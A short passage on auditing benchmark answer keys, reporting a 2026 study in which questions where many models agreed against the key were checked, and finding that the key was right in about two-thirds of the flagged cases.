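A simpler method is to look for questions where many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tried this on tests of cybersecurity knowledge. It flagged 1,140 questions, and GPT-5.4 compared 998 of them with authoritative sources:

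| Verdict on the flagged answer key | Questions |
|---|---|
| Key correct | 653 |
| Key wrong | 238 |
| Key and models' answer both wrong | 16 |
| Uncertain | 91 |

People rechecked 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46. The models' agreement helped find questions to check, but in about two-thirds of the cases the answer key was right and the models had made the same mistake. Replacing the key with the models' answer every time would have corrected at most 238 questions and introduced errors in 653.
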